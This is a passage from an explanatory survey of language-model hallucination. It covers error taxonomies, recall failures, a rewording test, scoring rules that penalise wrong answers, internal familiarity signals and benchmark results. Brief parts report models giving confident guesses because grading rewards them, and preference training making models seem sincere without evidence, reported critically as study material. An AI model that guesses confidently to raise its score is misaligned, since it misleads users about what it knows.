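- Type A: the correct fact was there, but the model still got it wrong.
- Type B: an incorrect fact was there, or a correct one that loses its meaning out of context.
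- Type C: the data contained neither, and the model over-generalised.

In the library example, a model that answers "five" because of the newspaper's misprint makes a Type B error. If the training data also included the town's website with the right number, the error is Type A as well. An answer of "six" is Type C if the data had nothing on the subject.

To find out which types occur, Ravichander and colleagues searched large text collections for traces of the errors. In one case, they looked at computer code in which models had imported packages (ready-made pieces of software) that are missing from the official Python index. The share of these package names that appeared in the training text ranged from 38% for OLMo (28 of 73) to 72% for Llama 3 70B (21 of 29).

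Names such as "my_class" and "your_module" suggest how this happens. A programmer can import a file from their own project the same way they import a public package, so the line is correct in the original code but useless anywhere else. Other names belonged to discontinued packages or to parts of larger ones. These are Type B errors, even though most of the people who wrote the original lines made no mistake.

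For questions about where US senators had studied, by contrast, the right answer was commonly in the text collection, which makes the Llama models' errors Type A. The third case involved questions about meetings that could not have happened, such as one between Friedrich Nietzsche and James Watt, who died 25 years before Nietzsche was born. The two names rarely appeared in the same document, so the models had probably not picked up the story from anywhere.

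Tracing false names to training data has limits. OLMo was the only model in the code study with published training data, so for the others, Ravichander and colleagues searched public collections that the developers may have used. Finding a false name in the data does not prove that the model got it from there. The sample was also small, with a few dozen names per model.

*PRISM* (Wu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) sorts hallucinations into four types by what goes wrong in the model's work, rather than in its reading. In a knowledge error, the model has stored something wrong or outdated, and with missing knowledge it has stored nothing useful. In a reasoning error, it has the facts but combines them badly, and in an instruction error it breaks an explicit constraint, such as a word limit. The test has 65 tasks with 9,448 items, each meant to provoke only one type of error. For example, the items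 for missing knowledge include news from after most models' training and descriptions of made-up entities, while those for reasoning supply every premise.

The evaluation covered 24 models, the newest from late 2025. Its "hallucination rate" is 100 minus the score, so it counts every kind of failure and is not comparable with rates that count abstentions separately. Claude Opus 4.5 had the lowest average rate across the four types of failure, at 13.9%, followed by Gemini 3 Pro at 14.3% and Gemini 3 Flash at 15.6%. Llama 3 8B had the highest, at 32.0%. Reasoning was the weakest area for every model except Gemini 2.5 Pro. Claude Opus 4.5, for example, had a rate of 19.7% on reasoning and 6.4% on missing knowledge.

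Wu and colleagues also tried remedies on a small model, Llama 3.1 8B, and found that improving results in one area could make them much worse in another. The figures are failure rates, so lower is better.

| Version of the model | Knowledge errors | Missing knowledge | Instructions | Reasoning (maths) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 43.2% | 12.0% | 35.3% | 95.0% |
| Trained to follow instructions | 38.6% | 11.8% | 33.8% | 95.2% |
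| Trained on worked maths problems | 67.0% | 29.6% | 61.9% | 89.1% |

Changing the number of worked examples in the prompt made almost no difference. The maths training cut maths failures by 6 points and raised knowledge errors by 24. These results come from one small model and one narrow set of problems, so they don't show that better reasoning harms factual accuracy in general.

One weakness of the design is that it assigns the four labels to questions, even though whether knowledge is missing depends on the model. About 40% of the "missing knowledge" items test specialist knowledge, and some come from public question sets such as SciQ and PubMedQA, which a large model may well have learned. When a model gets one of those items wrong, nobody can tell from the label whether it lacked the fact or failed to use it.

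### Ignorance and error despite knowledge

Kim and colleagues asked 24 first authors which dimensions were most important for classifying hallucinations. Nineteen chose whether a model lacks the relevant knowledge or misapplies it, more than chose any other option.

In *Distinguishing Ignorance from Error in LLM Hallucinations*, Simhi, Herzig and colleagues (2024) built an early test to distinguish a model that does not know an answer from one that knows it but still gets it wrong. They asked a model each trivia question six times, once at temperature zero and five times at 0.5. They concluded that the model did not know the answer if all six responses were wrong, and that it did if all six were right. When it knew the answer, they then tried to make it respond incorrectly. They set aside questions that received both right and wrong responses.

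The researchers changed the prompt in four ways. The mildest version asked for factual and precise answers. Another rewrote the request in the voice of a character, and a third told a story, complete with typing errors, about a weak student called Bob who only needed to pass a test. The harshest first showed the model three wrong answers to other questions. Across three small models and two question sets, between 4% and 24% of the answers a model had known became wrong. Even the mildest version could cause an error. Llama 3.1 8B gave the polar bear as Greenland's national animal under the normal prompt, but the Arctic fox when the prompt asked for factual answers.

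Simhi and colleagues then added a sentence asking for factual answers regardless of any problems in the text. This corrected between 9% and 51% of the errors models made despite knowing the answer, depending on the model and the setting, but at most 3.2% of the errors they made because they didn't know it. This is decent evidence that the two kinds of error really are different. However, it covers only the clearest cases, and most of the difficulty presumably lies in the intermediate cases they left out.

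Later work suggests that large models seldom lack the relevant fact. *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?* (2026) reports that frontier models such as Gemini 3 Pro and GPT-5 had encoded 95–98% of the facts tested, yet failed to recall 26–34% of them when answering directly. When the models could write out their working first, that share fell to 11–12%. Failed recall accounted for more than 70% of GPT-5.2's errors. This pattern seems to result from model size. In Google's Gemma 3 family, the share of facts that a model had not encoded fell from 85% in the smallest version to 23% in the largest, and failed recall made up a growing share of the remaining errors.

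Training can also make a stored fact harder for a model to recall. *Knowing but Not Saying* (2026) tested a model before and after supervised fine-tuning on TriviaQA, a set of trivia questions. Accuracy on open questions fell from 63.1% to 43.8%, while accuracy on multiple-choice questions about the same facts barely changed. A good multiple-choice score may overstate what a model knows, because picking an answer from a list is easier than producing it, but this could not explain why only the open-question score fell.

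### The rewording test

Kim and colleagues turn the distinction between ignorance and failed recall into a rule for labelling any wrong answer. They put a question to a model in its original wording, then again in several equivalent wordings, with different instructions and different sampling settings. None of the variants may contain a hint. The label follows from the answers:

1. If the answer to the original wording is right, there is no hallucination.
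2. If it is wrong but any variant produces the right answer, the question is a semantic illusion for that model.
3. If no variant produces the right answer but at least one draws an admission of doubt, the label is expressed uncertainty.
4. If every answer is wrong and none admits doubt, the question is a confabulation.

The term "semantic illusion" comes from psychology. People asked how many animals of each kind Moses took on the ark tend to answer "two", although they know that the ark was Noah's. "Confabulation" is a worse choice of term because other researchers use it differently. According to *Distortion Instead of Hallucination*, Farquhar and colleagues apply it to arbitrary answers that change when someone repeats the same question. A model that always says the library has six branches, when it has four, confabulates only in Kim and colleagues' sense. If a model instead answers "six",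 then "four", then "nine", Farquhar and colleagues would call this confabulation, but Kim and colleagues would call it a semantic illusion because one of the answers was correct.

The experiment tested two open models, Llama 3.1 8B and Gemma 3 12B, on questions from TriviaQA and from SimpleQA, another set of short factual questions. The models had to answer from their weights alone. The experiment used up to 30 rewordings of each question, three instructions that asked for just an answer, and five sampling settings. A second round added a fourth instruction, which invited the model to say "I don't know" if it was uncertain. With ten rewordings, the wrong answers divided as follows.

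| | Confabulation | Semantic illusion | Expressed uncertainty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Without the invitation | 36% | 62% | 2% |
| With the invitation | 4% | 64% | 32% |

In both rounds, more than 60% of the questions a model got wrong were ones it could answer correctly under another condition. The invitation hardly changed that share, but it turned nearly all the confabulations into expressed uncertainty. It is to some extent an easy remedy, but a single "I don't know" under any variant is enough to move a question out of the confabulation category. A user who asked one of the questions in the 32% only once would therefore not necessarily have received a warning.

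Kim and colleagues next ran 14 published methods for detecting or correcting hallucinations on the same questions. They gave the methods only the original wording, not the labels. Seven of the methods rely on an estimate of the model's uncertainty. Without the invitation, these seven corrected about 30% of the semantic illusions they detected and about 4% of the confabulations. With the invitation, the figures were 30% and 2%.

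Methods that bring in outside knowledge did better on confabulations, correcting about 20%. That is still low, given that these methods are meant to supply the missing fact, and they corrected semantic illusions more often. Kim and colleagues suggest that success depends on whether the added material contains the fact the model lacks.

The results for detection are less clear. The uncertainty-based methods gave their highest hallucination scores to responses in which the model had already expressed uncertainty. On average, they missed 34% of confabulations without the invitation and 50% with it, when only the most persistent ones remained. But the seven methods varied widely, with standard deviations of 26 and 34 points, so one or two of them could account for much of the rise. The gap in correction rates is much more reliable, with standard deviations of 7 or 8 points.

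Methods that look for doubt in the wording of an answer were the worst at detecting confabulations, which makes sense because confabulations by definition contain no such doubt. Among the uncertainty-based methods, those that read the model's internal activity did best.

### How far to trust the labels

Kim and colleagues acknowledge that the labels depend on which rewordings someone tries. Trying more rewordings can change a label from confabulation to semantic illusion but never the reverse, because a correct answer to an earlier rewording still counts. They therefore treat the share of confabulations as an upper limit on what the model cannot reach.

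They also measured how many rewordings the labels need to become stable. Labels based on about ten rewordings agreed with those based on all 30 at roughly 0.8 on Cohen's kappa, which corrects for chance and equals 1 when agreement is perfect. This is reassuring about the number of rewordings, but the ten came from the same pool as the 30, so the comparison doesn't test whether a quite different way of asking would change the labels.

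The more serious problem is luck, because one correct answer among dozens is enough to classify an error as a semantic illusion. Suppose a model has no information about which of five oceans a trench lies in and picks one at random for each of ten rewordings. The chance of at least one correct answer is 1 − 0.8¹⁰, or about 89%. The question would then probably count as one the model could answer, even though all ten answers were guesses.

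The paper's appendices contain a partial reply. For the median semantic illusion, Gemma answered correctly on 17% of the rewordings and Llama on 13%, or about five and four out of 30. Guessing could explain these rates for some questions but not others. They are no better than chance when the answer is one of the five oceans. But if the answer is a surname that a blind guess would get right 1% of the time, only about one in 86,000 sets of 30 independent tries would produce five or more correct answers.

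But half of the semantic illusions fall below the median, and Kim and colleagues neither estimate what guessing would produce nor require a minimum number of correct answers. They do show that the rewordings leave the probability of the right answer about the same on average. This addresses the suspicion that some rewordings contained hints, but not the possibility that some correct answers were lucky. Guessing probably accounts for some of the 62%, and its share is likely to be largest for questions with few plausible answers.

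Other tests are stricter. Simhi and colleagues count a model as knowing an answer only if it gets it right six times out of six, which makes a lucky pass very unlikely but excludes anything the model knows less reliably. *On the Tip of the Tongue* (2026) supplies the first token of the correct answer and has the model complete it. As a control, it also supplies wrong first tokens that fit the same type of answer and were as probable as the correct one beforehand. The rewording test would benefit from a similar control.

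A third objection is that the main result is circular. If a confabulation is by definition an error that rewording cannot fix, it is unsurprising that methods based on rewording fail. Kim and colleagues reply that the gap also appears for methods that do no rewording, such as those that act on the model's internal states. That is a fair answer, but it does not remove the problem entirely. A semantic illusion is a question that the model sometimes answers correctly, so drawing a new answer at random would correct some of them, with a success rate of 13–17% in the median case. The uncertainty-based methods achieved 30%, which is better, but perhaps not by as much as it seems.

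### Which remedy suits which type

When an answer is unfaithful to a supplied text, that text already contains the information needed to correct it. The natural remedy is therefore to compare each claim with the text rather than fetch more documents. *HalluScan* describes models that judge whether one passage follows from another as particularly effective for this.

Errors copied from the training data call for better data or an authoritative list to check outputs against. For example, a program can look up every imported package in the Python Package Index before anyone runs the code. Training the model to express uncertainty is less promising for these errors, because a model trained on many repetitions of a false statement is unlikely to be uncertain about it.

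If the model lacks the fact, someone has to supply it or the model has to abstain. Ravichander and colleagues point out that retrieval can help with obscure facts but fails when the collection it searches lacks the answer, and that admitting uncertainty may then work better. Rewording the question rarely helps in these cases, as the low correction rates in experiments by Simhi and colleagues and by Kim and colleagues indicate.

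If the model has the fact but fails to produce it, there are less demanding options. In *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?*, letting the model write out its reasoning removed more than half of the recall failures. *Beyond Reasoning* (2026) describes a more lasting fix, which uses reinforcement learning to reward a model for correct answers it rarely produces. This makes recall more reliable without adding new facts. It can work only if the model sometimes produces the right answer, so it can help with semantic illusions but not with confabulations.

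Kim and colleagues therefore advise developers to try rewording before they add outside knowledge. Every label in the rewording test depends on knowing the right answer, so developers can run it on questions with known answers, but ordinary users can't rely on it. A user who asks the same thing five ways and gets five different replies learns that the model is unreliable on the subject, but not which reply to believe. Choosing the most common reply isn't safe either, because in a typical semantic illusion the right answer appears in only about one reply in six or seven.

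## Why models guess instead of saying they do not know

The models that Kim and colleagues tested often admitted doubt when invited to, but rarely otherwise. Even a direct request can fail. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, asked the open model DeepSeek-V3 for Adam Tauman Kalai's birthday and told it to answer only if it knew. In three attempts it gave 3 July, 15 June and 1 January, all of which were wrong because Kalai was born in the autumn.

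Three of the paper's four authors worked at OpenAI and the fourth at Georgia Tech. They argue that pretraining makes some false statements statistically unavoidable, and that the tests developers use to compare models then reward guessing. *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (2026), the revised version in *Nature*, adds experiments on commercial models.

### Pretraining: why clean data still produces errors

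Kalai and colleagues show that a pretrained model will produce some errors even if its training text contains none, so false statements in that text are not the only cause of hallucination.

They do this by comparing two tasks, writing a statement and judging whether a given statement is valid. The judging test is half valid statements, drawn from the same source as the training text, and half plausible errors picked at random. Any language model can take this test. A researcher looks up the probability that the model assigns to a statement and counts the statement as "valid" if the probability is above a cutoff, which is 1 divided by the number of possible errors. The theorem links the model's results on the two tasks:

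error rate in writing ≥ 2 × (misclassification rate in judging) − |V|/|E| − δ

- |V|/|E| is the number of valid statements divided by the number of plausible errors. It is tiny when there are many ways to be wrong.
- δ is a mismatch between the model and its training text. It compares the share of the model's output that lies above the cutoff with the share of real text that does.

To see where the bound comes from, suppose that 30% of real text consists of true statements that the model rates below the cutoff. If δ is near zero, about 30% of the model's own output is below the cutoff too. Little of that output can be true, because there are few true statements and each has a very low probability. The rest must be errors, so the model is wrong nearly 30% of the time. In the judging test, the same true statements make up 30% of the valid half, or 15% of the whole test, which is why the bound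 has a factor of two.

A birthday example shows how tight the bound can be. Suppose the training text never gives the birthday of a woman called Ana Reis, and the model assigns each of the 365 possible dates a probability of 1/365. This is just below the cutoff of 1/364, so the model classifies every date as an error. It misclassifies only the true date, which makes up half the test, so the misclassification rate is 50%. No date is above the cutoff, so δ is zero, and the bound is 100% − 1/364, or 99.73%. A random date is wrong 364 times out of 365, which is also 99.73%.

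A model that always answers "I don't know" never makes an error, which is consistent with the theorem. All of its output is a single reply above the cutoff, whereas the text about birthdays gives dates, so δ is 100% and the bound drops below zero. But pretraining pushes a model away from this solution, because "I don't know" is a very poor prediction of text that gives dates. More generally, if a model puts too much or too little weight on the statements above the cutoff, scaling all their probabilities by one factor would improve its predictions. Training will usually find an adjustment that simple, so δ should end up small.

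Kalai and colleagues call δ a measure of calibration, but it is a weaker and rather different notion than the match between confidence and accuracy described earlier. A model can be well calibrated in the everyday sense, because it abstains whenever it is unsure, and still have a large δ.

### Facts that appear only once

A model cannot work out one person's birthday from other people's, so it has to guess if the date was not in its training text. The share of facts that appear exactly once in that text gives an estimate of how often the model will have to guess.

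Suppose a text mentions birthdays 100 times. Eight celebrities account for ten mentions each, and 20 other people appear once each. If we remove one mention at random, there is a 20% chance that the person appears nowhere else in the text. This is the share of mentions, not of people, since 20 of the 28 people appear only once. The next mention from the same source should therefore concern someone new about 20% of the time, and the model's guess at that person's birthday will almost always be wrong. This estimator goes back to Alan Turing.

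For facts of this kind, Kalai and colleagues prove that, with at least 99% probability,

hallucination rate ≥ (share seen once) − 2/|E| − (35 + 6 ln N)/√N − δ

where N is the number of training examples and |E| is now the number of wrong answers per question. The correction for N matters a good deal. With a seen-once share of 20%, a δ of zero and 100 million examples, the floor is 18.0%. With one million examples it is 7.7%, and with 10,000 the correction alone exceeds 90%, so the bound is useless. They also prove that a calibrated model can get close to the floor. In the case with 100 million examples, one exists with a rate of at most about 20.1%.

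Adding "I don't know" to the training text does not remove the minimum rate of hallucination. A pretrained model learns to abstain about as often as the writers of that text did, but someone writing an obituary usually knows the date of birth. The writer therefore states the date without doubt, even though the model should be unsure of it.

The floor explains only some hallucinations. It is close to zero for national capitals, which appear many times in training data, and models rarely get those wrong. Books and articles also tend to appear many times, on publishers' pages and in CVs and reference lists, yet invented references are among the best-known hallucinations. Kalai and colleagues suggest that a neural network is worse than a database at storing titles.

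"Why Language Models Hallucinate" also attributes miscounted letters to a poor fit between model and task. In ten trials, DeepSeek-V3 counted two or three Ds in "DEEPSEEK", a word it receives as the tokens D, EEP, SEE and K. A related model, R1, spelled the word out first and found the single D. The explanation also doesn't cover failures to recall stored facts, although evidence in the previous section suggests that frontier models have stored nearly all the facts researchers tested.

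The mathematics also depends on how truth is defined. *Innovation* (2026) points out that in Kalai and Vempala's 2024 framework, from which the newer bound developed, a fact is whatever belongs to the source of the documents. Under that definition, a model trained on Wikipedia would hallucinate whenever it stated something absent from Wikipedia, even if it was true. The newer version avoids this by separating valid statements from errors at the outset.

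### What later training changes

The bound applies to models straight after pretraining. Developers then fine-tune them and train them on people's preferences, which has mixed effects on guessing.

Fine-tuning can teach a model to abstain. Google's developers included examples of refusals when they trained Gemma 2 and reported better factuality. But fine-tuning can also teach a model to guess. Kalai and colleagues cite 2024 work by Gekhman and colleagues, who fine-tuned a model on facts that were new to it and saw hallucinations fall and then rise. A plausible reason is that a model trained to state facts missing from its weights learns to answer without a basis.

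Preference training reduces some falsehoods, including conspiracy theories and common misconceptions, but also seems to inflate confidence. OpenAI's charts show that GPT-4 was well calibrated on multiple-choice questions before reinforcement learning and less so afterward. *Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance* (Moon, 2026) reports the same effect in four families of open models with 3 to 8 billion parameters. Between supervised fine-tuning and preference training, the gap between the models' confidence and their accuracy grew by an average of 9.3 percentage points, while accuracy barely changed.

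This change in calibration is less serious than it sounds, because most of it disappeared when Moon rescaled the models' probabilities with a suitable temperature. The probabilities still separated more likely answers from less likely ones about as well as before, but they had become too extreme. In all four families, the score on a test that penalised wrong answers also rose after preference training.

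Şenol and colleagues cite DeVilling, who more harshly calls a preference-trained model a "polite liar" because its training rewards seeming sincere over having evidence. They also cite Feng and colleagues, who found that models trained on human feedback decline some questions they could answer and confidently answer others that have no answer. If so, part of the problem is that models decline the wrong questions.

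### Why right-or-wrong grading rewards guessing

Most tests of language models give one point for a correct answer and nothing for a wrong answer or an "I don't know". Guessing therefore has a higher expected score than abstaining whenever the guess has any chance of being right. For example, a model that guesses at 365 unknown birthdays would score one point on average, but would score zero if it declined to answer.

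Kalai and colleagues found that nine of the ten influential tests they examined gave no credit for declining to answer. The tenth, WildBench, has AI graders score replies out of ten. Under its rubric, an unhelpful "I don't know" might earn 3 or 4, while a fair answer containing hallucinations could earn 5 or 6.

Counting only correct answers distorts the comparison between two OpenAI models. On SimpleQA, o4-mini answered 20.6% of the questions correctly and 76.8% wrongly. GPT-5-mini answered 16.0% correctly and 20.8% wrongly, and abstained on the remaining 63.2%. On accuracy alone, o4-mini ranks higher. When the researchers told both models to guess because only correct answers counted, GPT-5-mini abstained on just 1.5% and answered 21.8% correctly, compared with 20.2% for o4-mini. GPT-5-mini's correct answers rose by about 6 percentage points and its wrong answers by 56, so roughly one in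 ten of its extra guesses was right.

The remedy that Kalai and colleagues propose is a penalty for wrong answers, stated in the question itself. The examiner picks a confidence threshold *t*. A correct answer earns 1 point, "I don't know" earns 0, and a wrong answer costs *t*/(1 − *t*) points. A model whose answer has a probability *p* of being right can then expect

*p* − (1 − *p*) × *t*/(1 − *t*)

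points from answering. This simplifies to (*p* − *t*)/(1 − *t*), which is positive only when *p* is greater than *t*.

For a threshold of 75%, the penalty for a wrong answer is 0.75/0.25, or 3 points (the 2025 preprint misprints it as 2). At 60% confidence, answering scores 0.6 − 0.4 × 3 = −0.6 points on average, so the model should abstain. At 90% confidence, it scores 0.9 − 0.1 × 3 = +0.6, so the model should answer. At exactly 75%, answering and abstaining both average 0 points.

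Penalizing wrong answers is an old practice that several Indian entrance exams use and the American SAT once used. Researchers had also applied it to language models, mostly without stating the penalty in the prompt. Kalai and colleagues want the prompt to state it, an approach they later called an "open rubric", because otherwise developers have to guess how cautious a model should be. They also want mainstream tests to include these penalties, since developers can ignore a separate hallucination test.

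### Tests of the scoring rule

The *Nature* paper tested the idea on four frontier models with the 4,326 SimpleQA questions. It also added a simple safeguard, in which a model answers twice and abstains if it judges the answers inconsistent. The first two columns of figures below come from the ordinary test, with no rule in the prompt. The wrong-answer rates are calculated from the published scores and may be off by a point because of rounding. The last column gives the average score when the prompt stated a rule equivalent to a penalty of 1.

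| Model | Correct, without → with safeguard | Wrong, without → with safeguard | Score under stated rule, without → with safeguard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 71% → 61% | 28% → 9% | 0.46 → 0.55 |
| GPT-5 | 49% → 42% | 44% → 14% | 0.18 → 0.30 |
| Grok 4 | 49% → 36% | 47% → 15% | 0.22 → 0.26 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 37% → 34% | 30% → 20% | 0.14 → 0.17 |

With the safeguard, GPT-5 gave two thirds fewer wrong answers, but a developer who looked only at accuracy would reject it. Under the stated rule, the safeguard helped every model.

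It also helped when the stated penalty was zero, but that result is weaker evidence because the researchers changed the safeguard there so that the model chose the better of its two answers instead of abstaining.

All four models abstained more often as the stated threshold rose, but not often enough. At penalties of 3 and 9, each scored below zero without the safeguard and would have done better by declining every question.

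Smaller models hardly respond to the threshold. Moon gave the rule to 12 versions of open models from three stages of training in the four families. Some prompts also contained the line "Reply with only your answer, or with 'I abstain'." The table shows how often the models abstained on average.

| Prompt | No rule | Threshold 50% | Threshold 75% | Threshold 90% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Without the extra line | 4% | 24% | 20% | 19% |
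| With the extra line | 54% | 93% | 91% | 92% |

Raising the threshold should increase abstention, but abstention fell slightly in both rows. Adding one line about the format of the reply affected abstention far more than changing the stakes did. Someone who ran only the test with a 75% threshold and the extra line would see 91% abstention and might conclude that the models were following the rule.

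The models might not have known how likely they were to be right, so Moon also supplied the probability. The prompt showed a model its own earlier answer, stated, for example, that the answer had an 80% chance of being correct, and asked whether to give it. A model following the rule would give that answer at a threshold of 50% and withhold it at 90%. On a scale where 1 means following the rule exactly and 0 means ignoring the threshold, the models averaged 0.037.

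Other 2026 experiments support the same conclusion. In *Are LLM Decisions Faithful to Verbal Confidence?*, the prompt stated the penalty, but the model had to work out the best threshold. According to Moon's summary, the abstention rate barely changed as the penalty grew, although scores improved when the researchers later applied a threshold to the models' stated confidence.

The prompts in *I-CALM* (2026) set scores of 1 for a correct answer, −1 for a wrong one and, in one version, 0.4 for "I don't know". That reward raises the confidence a model needs before answering scores better on average than abstaining, from 50% to 70%. Moon reports that models responded far more to the reward for abstaining than to the size of the penalty for wrong answers.

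### Can training or outside software do better?

A developer can build the penalty into training instead of the prompt. *Reinforcement Learning Done Right for Explicit Confidence Targets* (2026) describes two such methods. TruthRL uses a penalty of 1, which corresponds to a confidence threshold of 50%, and Reinforced Hesitation trains a separate model for each penalty. The drawback is that each model has one fixed level of caution, whatever people use it for.

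Moon tried to train a single model, OLMo 3 7B, to follow thresholds in general, using examples at 50% and 90%. The trained model answered 17% of questions at a threshold of 30%, which it had not seen in training, and 31% at 50%, although a stricter threshold should lead to fewer answers. At 75% it answered 1% of questions, but more than 93% when asked to keep the reply to a few words. A second model, Qwen2.5 7B, did better with the same training and scored above zero at the unseen threshold of 75%. Moon used one training recipe on small models, so larger models or other recipes may not fail in this way.

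Software outside the model can also apply the threshold. Moon had each model estimate the probability that its own answer was true, corrected the estimates using questions with known answers, and released only answers whose corrected estimates were above the threshold. This worked well at a threshold of 50%. But when Moon derived the corrections from TriviaQA and applied them to PopQA, which includes many questions about obscure subjects, the result at a threshold of 75% was worse than abstaining on every question.

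### Objections to the scoring remedy

The scoring rule gives a model an incentive to abstain but does not indicate which questions it should abstain on. *Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?* (2026) notes that the incentive created by an equivalent rule does not ensure that a model can accurately estimate its chance of success.

Kalai and colleagues concede that real users rarely state a confidence threshold, so a test without one is closer to ordinary use. *Why RAGs Hallucinate* (2026) tests commercial retrieval products this way to measure how they behave as sold. It applies a penalty of 4, equivalent to a threshold of 80%, without stating it in the prompts.

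Kalai and colleagues show that common tests reward guessing, but not how much of the guessing in current models results from those tests. OpenAI built GPT-5-mini when leaderboards ranked models mainly by accuracy, yet it abstained on 63% of SimpleQA questions, so a developer can evidently choose caution anyway. Better scoring would make that choice less harmful to a model's ranking.

### Signals inside the model

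To abstain when it should, a model needs an internal signal that differs between familiar and unfamiliar subjects. *Do I Know This Entity?* (Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues, 2024) reports such signals in two versions of Gemma 2 and reproduces the findings in Llama 3.1 8B.

They asked the models about basketball players, films, cities and songs. They called a subject "known" if the model got at least two facts about it right and "unknown" if it got them all wrong, and dropped the rest. Then they used sparse autoencoders, which break a model's internal activity into many separate signals, only a few of which are active at a time. Some signals were active almost only on known subjects and others almost only on unknown ones. The signals that best separated the two groups were in the middle layers and worked for all four kinds of subject. The "known" signal was active on "Michael Jordan" and "Yellow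 Submarine", and the "unknown" signal on "Michael Joordan" and "Turquoise Submarine".

To test whether the signals affect behaviour, the researchers changed them. When they strengthened the "unknown" signal in the smaller Gemma model, it refused almost every question, including one about a famous player. When they removed that signal from the weights, refusals of questions about unknown subjects fell sharply. Strengthening the "known" signal reduced refusals only slightly, but in one case it led the model to make up an answer about Wilson Brown, a player who does not exist, where the unaltered model had declined to answer.

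In a normal answer, components called attention heads collect facts associated with a name and carry them to the point where the model writes its reply. The "unknown" signal works at least partly by weakening these heads' attention to the name. The researchers found the signals in the pretrained version of Gemma, before any fine-tuning, but the same signals also controlled refusals in the chat version. Fine-tuning therefore seems to have adapted existing familiarity signals to control refusals.

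Anthropic's 2025 paper *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* describes a similar arrangement in Claude 3.5 Haiku. According to the paper, signals that lead the model to decline are active by default, and familiar names suppress them. This suggests that the model can guess when a name is familiar enough to switch off the refusal but the model has not stored the particular fact. When the researchers asked for a paper by Andrej Karpathy, the model named a well-known one that he did not write.

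This explanation fits many invented answers, but the evidence for it has limits. Ferrando and colleagues tested small models on questions about named things, and the effects were weaker in the larger Gemma model. The changes they made to the model's activity were also large, about twice the size of its normal activity at that point. The experiments show that the signal can cause a model to invent an answer, but not how many everyday hallucinations start that way.

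More recent work extends the idea from familiar names to confidence in general. *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* (2026) let models abstain freely on 1,000 questions and tested whether confidence predicted abstention after controlling for question difficulty and topic. The paper reports that it did, and that in one model confidence drove the decision. The larger models also abstained more when told to use a higher confidence threshold, but they did not follow the threshold accurately. GPT-4o still abstained on 47% of questions at a threshold of 10%. Models therefore seem to have a usable confidence signal and to act on it, but written instructions adjust that behaviour poorly.

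### Is hallucination inevitable?

In *Hallucination is Inevitable* (2024), Ziwei Xu, Sanjay Jain and Mohan Kankanhalli argued that no training method can eliminate hallucination. *A comprehensive taxonomy of hallucinations in Large Language Models* (Cossio, 2025) sets out their proof, which uses diagonalisation.

All possible language models can be put in a numbered list, with each stage of a model's training as a separate entry, and all possible questions can be put in another. The correct answers can then be defined so that the answer to question 1 differs from model 1's, the answer to question 2 differs from those of models 1 and 2, and so on. Model 5, for example, is wrong on question 5 and every question after it. With correct answers defined this way, every model is wrong on infinitely many questions, however much it is trained.

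The proof is valid, but it assumes that every question has exactly one correct answer, that any other output counts as a hallucination, and that the model is a computable procedure that learns from examples of questions and correct answers. The "truth" can be any computable function, including one built to defeat the models on the list. The theorem shows that no model can answer every possible question correctly, which is useful to know for hard mathematical problems. Given these assumptions, however, it doesn't show that a model must be wrong about birthdays or court cases, or how often it will be wrong about anything.

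The second assumption matters most for abstention. Under it, "I don't know" counts as a hallucination when the correct answer is "Paris", because the two don't match. Few people would use the word that way. If abstaining is always acceptable, the proof no longer works, because no choice of correct answer can make "I don't know" wrong. Kalai and colleagues give a simple counterexample: a program that answers whatever its calculator and its database of questions and answers cover, and says "I don't know" to everything else. OpenAI took the same position when it announced their research in *Why language models hallucinate* (2025).

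The disagreement is therefore mostly about definitions. *Loki's Dance of Illusions* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2025) also calls hallucination unavoidable and defines it as any response outside the set of acceptable ones. Its formal definition does not mention abstention. If "I don't know" is an acceptable response to every question, a model can avoid hallucinating by always giving that answer.

Even a model that can abstain faces limits, because abstaining has drawbacks. The bound for pretrained models implies that a model that makes no errors must depart from the patterns of its training text. Kalai and colleagues also cite proofs by Kleinberg and Mullainathan and by Kalavasis and colleagues that, for broad classes of languages, a model that goes beyond its training examples must either produce some invalid output or fail to produce much of the valid output. The database program avoids invalid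 output, but it can't answer any question its makers did not foresee. A general chatbot has to determine when to abstain, and it can get this wrong. GPT-5-mini abstained on nearly two thirds of the SimpleQA questions and still gave more wrong answers than right ones.

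## How hallucination is measured apart from error

Accuracy does not distinguish a wrong answer from an "I don't know". The error rate, the share of questions a model answers wrongly, does distinguish them, but it depends heavily on the model's knowledge. To measure hallucination, a researcher has to look at how a model responds to the questions it can't answer correctly.

Suppose two models take the same 100-question test.

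| | Right | Wrong | Abstained | Error rate | Hallucination rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 80 | 15 | 5 | 15% | 75% |
| Model B | 40 | 20 | 40 | 20% | 33% |

The hallucination rate is the number of wrong answers divided by the number of questions the model failed to answer correctly, including those it declined to answer. Model A failed on 20 questions and gave a wrong answer to 15 of them, a rate of 75%. Model B failed on 60 and gave a wrong answer to 20, a rate of 33%. Model A makes fewer errors because it answers more questions correctly, but when it can't answer correctly, it usually gives a wrong answer instead of declining.

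The hallucination rate differs from the chance that an answer is wrong, though the two are easy to confuse. Model A gave 95 answers, of which 15 (16%) were wrong, while Model B gave 60, of which 20 (33%) were wrong. An answer from Model A on this test is therefore more likely to be right, even though Model A's hallucination rate is over twice as high. But Model B would give fewer wrong answers to a buyer whose staff mostly ask about things neither model knows. If both models behaved as they did on the test, Model A would give about 75 wrong answers to 100 such questions and Model B about 33.

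That projection is rough because the two rates come from different questions. Model A's rate is based on the 20 questions it missed, which are probably the hardest in the test, while Model B's includes many questions that were easy for Model A.

### AA-Omniscience

Artificial Analysis (2025), a firm that tests AI models, launched AA-Omniscience in November 2025 with 6,000 questions on 42 topics, in fields including law, health and software engineering. For version 1.1, released in October 2026, Artificial Analysis (2026) removed questions that had become too easy, revised ones that were ambiguous or wrong, and added new ones. According to the firm's *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology*, the new version has 3,000 questions, which each model answers once, in its own words and without tools such as web search.

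The live leaderboard, Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, defines the hallucination rate as in the example above, except that questions a model answered partly right also count among those it missed. It also gives a net score, the percentage right minus the percentage wrong.

The table combines the leaderboard with two release reports from Artificial Analysis, *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1* (October 2026) and *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (November 2026). "Effort" is a setting for how much reasoning a model does before it answers. Figures marked "about" are calculated from the published scores.

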